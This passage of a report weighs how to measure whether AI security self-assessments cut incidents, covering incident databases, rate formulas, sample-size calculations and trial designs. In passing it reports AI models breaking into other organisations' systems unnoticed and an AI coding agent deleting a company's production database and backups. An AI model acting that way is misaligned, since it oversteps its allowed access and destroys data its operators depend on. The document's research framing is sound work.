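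IBM's findings on causes are more useful. The causes often included compromised connections to other software, vulnerable applications and badly configured cloud services, much as in the PocketOS and Instagram cases. IBM found similar incident rates for open-source models and those from outside vendors, so a company probably can't avoid such incidents by buying a model instead of building one.

A survey like this counts only the incidents that people know about. When Anthropic contacted the organisations its models had broken into, the two it reached had not noticed the intrusions. Both would have truthfully left them out of a survey the week before.

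A regulator can inspect companies itself instead of relying on what they report. Bloomberg Government's *Australia Regulator Threatens Enforcement for Poor AI Controls* (2026) describes a review of banks, insurers and retirement funds by Australia's prudential regulator. The regulator found that firms were struggling to keep their security practices up to date with AI threats and relied too much on outside AI vendors. This is better evidence that the gaps exist, but the regulator did not compare incidents at firms with and without them.

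### What incident databases leave out

Several public databases collect AI incidents, mostly from the press. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) names three that researchers commonly use: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and the AIAAIC repository. Each defines an incident differently. AIAAIC's definition covers only events that become public, so it excludes leaks that companies fix without disclosing them.

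Raaj (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explains why such databases can't measure risk on their own. To turn a count into a rate, researchers also need to know how many systems are in use and what share of incidents gets reported:

incident rate = reported incidents ÷ (share reported × systems in use)

More incident reports don't necessarily mean that each AI system is at greater risk, because the number of systems and the share of incidents reported can also rise. Nobody has good figures for either. Suppose that companies run 50,000 systems in one year, 10% of incidents get reported, and a database receives 100 reports. The true rate is 100 ÷ (0.10 × 50,000) = 2%. If the next year there are 150,000 systems, 20% of incidents get reported, and the database receives 300 reports, the rate halves to 300 ÷ (0.20 × 150,000) = 1%, even though reports have tripled.

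Self-driving cars are an exception. Their operators have to report incidents, so Raaj could use reliable rates per distance travelled. Australia may introduce similar requirements for other AI. Its government plans to penalise AI companies that fail to notify it rapidly of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The number of reports would then rise even if security did not get worse.

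Many incidents in the databases have little to do with security checklists. In the sample of 133 incidents, 61% were misuse, 27% were unreliable outputs, and 5% were supply-chain failures. The retailer's assessment would not stop somebody from making a deepfake with another company's model. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* also suggests that its counts for bias and drift are low because these are often internal failures that companies don't disclose.

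The entries can also be wrong. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) includes an AI-written summary that lists "significant data loss" among the effects, although PocketOS and Railway both say that they recovered the data. An analyst who relied on such summaries would overstate the severity of this incident.

### What a proper test would need

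Suppose that 5% of AI systems have a security incident each year and that a self-assessment cuts this to 3.5%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power), and no more than a 5% chance of reporting one when there is none (the 5% level). A standard formula gives the number of systems needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

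Here p₁ and p₂ are the two incident rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. With these rates,

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0338) ÷ 0.015² ≈ 2,800.

The trial would therefore need about 5,600 systems in total, and would expect roughly 140 incidents in one group and 100 in the other. Small changes in the assumptions matter a lot:

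| Situation | Yearly incident rates | Systems in each group |
|---|---|---|
| The assessment halves incidents | 5% and 2.5% | 900 |
| The basic case | 5% and 3.5% | 2,800 |
| Researchers detect only half of the incidents | 2.5% and 1.75% | 5,800 |
| The trial counts only rare, severe incidents | 0.1% and 0.07% | 148,000 |

As the last row shows, a trial isn't feasible for the worst incidents, such as a model breaking into strangers' systems, because only a handful of companies run such models. The realistic alternative is detailed investigation. METR, an independent evaluation group, has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate Anthropic's four incidents with access to transcripts and staff.

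Systems also don't fail independently. If 500 companies in the trial use the same model and somebody publishes an attack on it, many of them may have an incident in the same week. The researchers should therefore split each supplier's customers evenly between the two groups. They should also assign whole companies instead of single systems, because a team that finds a carelessly handled key in one system will probably look for the same mistake in the others. If each company has ten systems whose outcomes are slightly correlated (a coefficient of 0.05), assigning whole companies raises the sample needed in the basic case from 2,800 to about 4,100 systems in each group.

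A randomized trial gives the clearest answer, because chance decides which companies do the assessment. The main difficulties are finding thousands of willing companies and keeping those in the comparison group from doing assessments too. Their customers may demand one halfway through the year, and researchers couldn't reasonably tell a company to refuse.

In a staggered rollout, every organization eventually gets the assessment, but the starting dates are random. A government could bring in its departments in four groups, one each quarter, and compare those that had started with those still waiting. The comparison has to be within the same quarter because a new model or a new attack can suddenly change everyone's risk. A staggered rollout is easier to get approved than withholding the assessment from half the departments, but it gives less information. By the last quarter no departments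 are left to compare with, and an assessment done in October has little time to prevent incidents by December. The order also has to be random, because officials will want to start with the riskiest systems, and that would make the assessment look harmful.

Insurance data would be the cheapest source, because insurers already have thousands of customers' answers to security questions and records of their losses. The data would have the same weaknesses as the Cyber Essentials figures, selection and unclaimed losses, and an insurer may not record whether an AI system was involved. An insurer could fix the selection problem by offering a random half of its customers a discount for completing an assessment, then comparing everyone who received the offer with everyone who didn't, whether or not they took it up. The discount would have to be generous, because if only a quarter took it up, the difference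 between the groups would shrink to a quarter of the true effect and the study would need more than 16 times as many customers as with full uptake.

Whichever design they choose, researchers could get an earlier and cheaper result by running their own attacks on the systems, with permission. If an agreed set of test attacks succeeded against 30% of unassessed systems and 20% of assessed ones, about 290 systems in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The attackers shouldn't know which systems have been assessed. The trial would measure resistance to the chosen attacks, not incidents, so it would miss an accident like the one at PocketOS unless the testers also gave the agents routine work and watched what they deleted.
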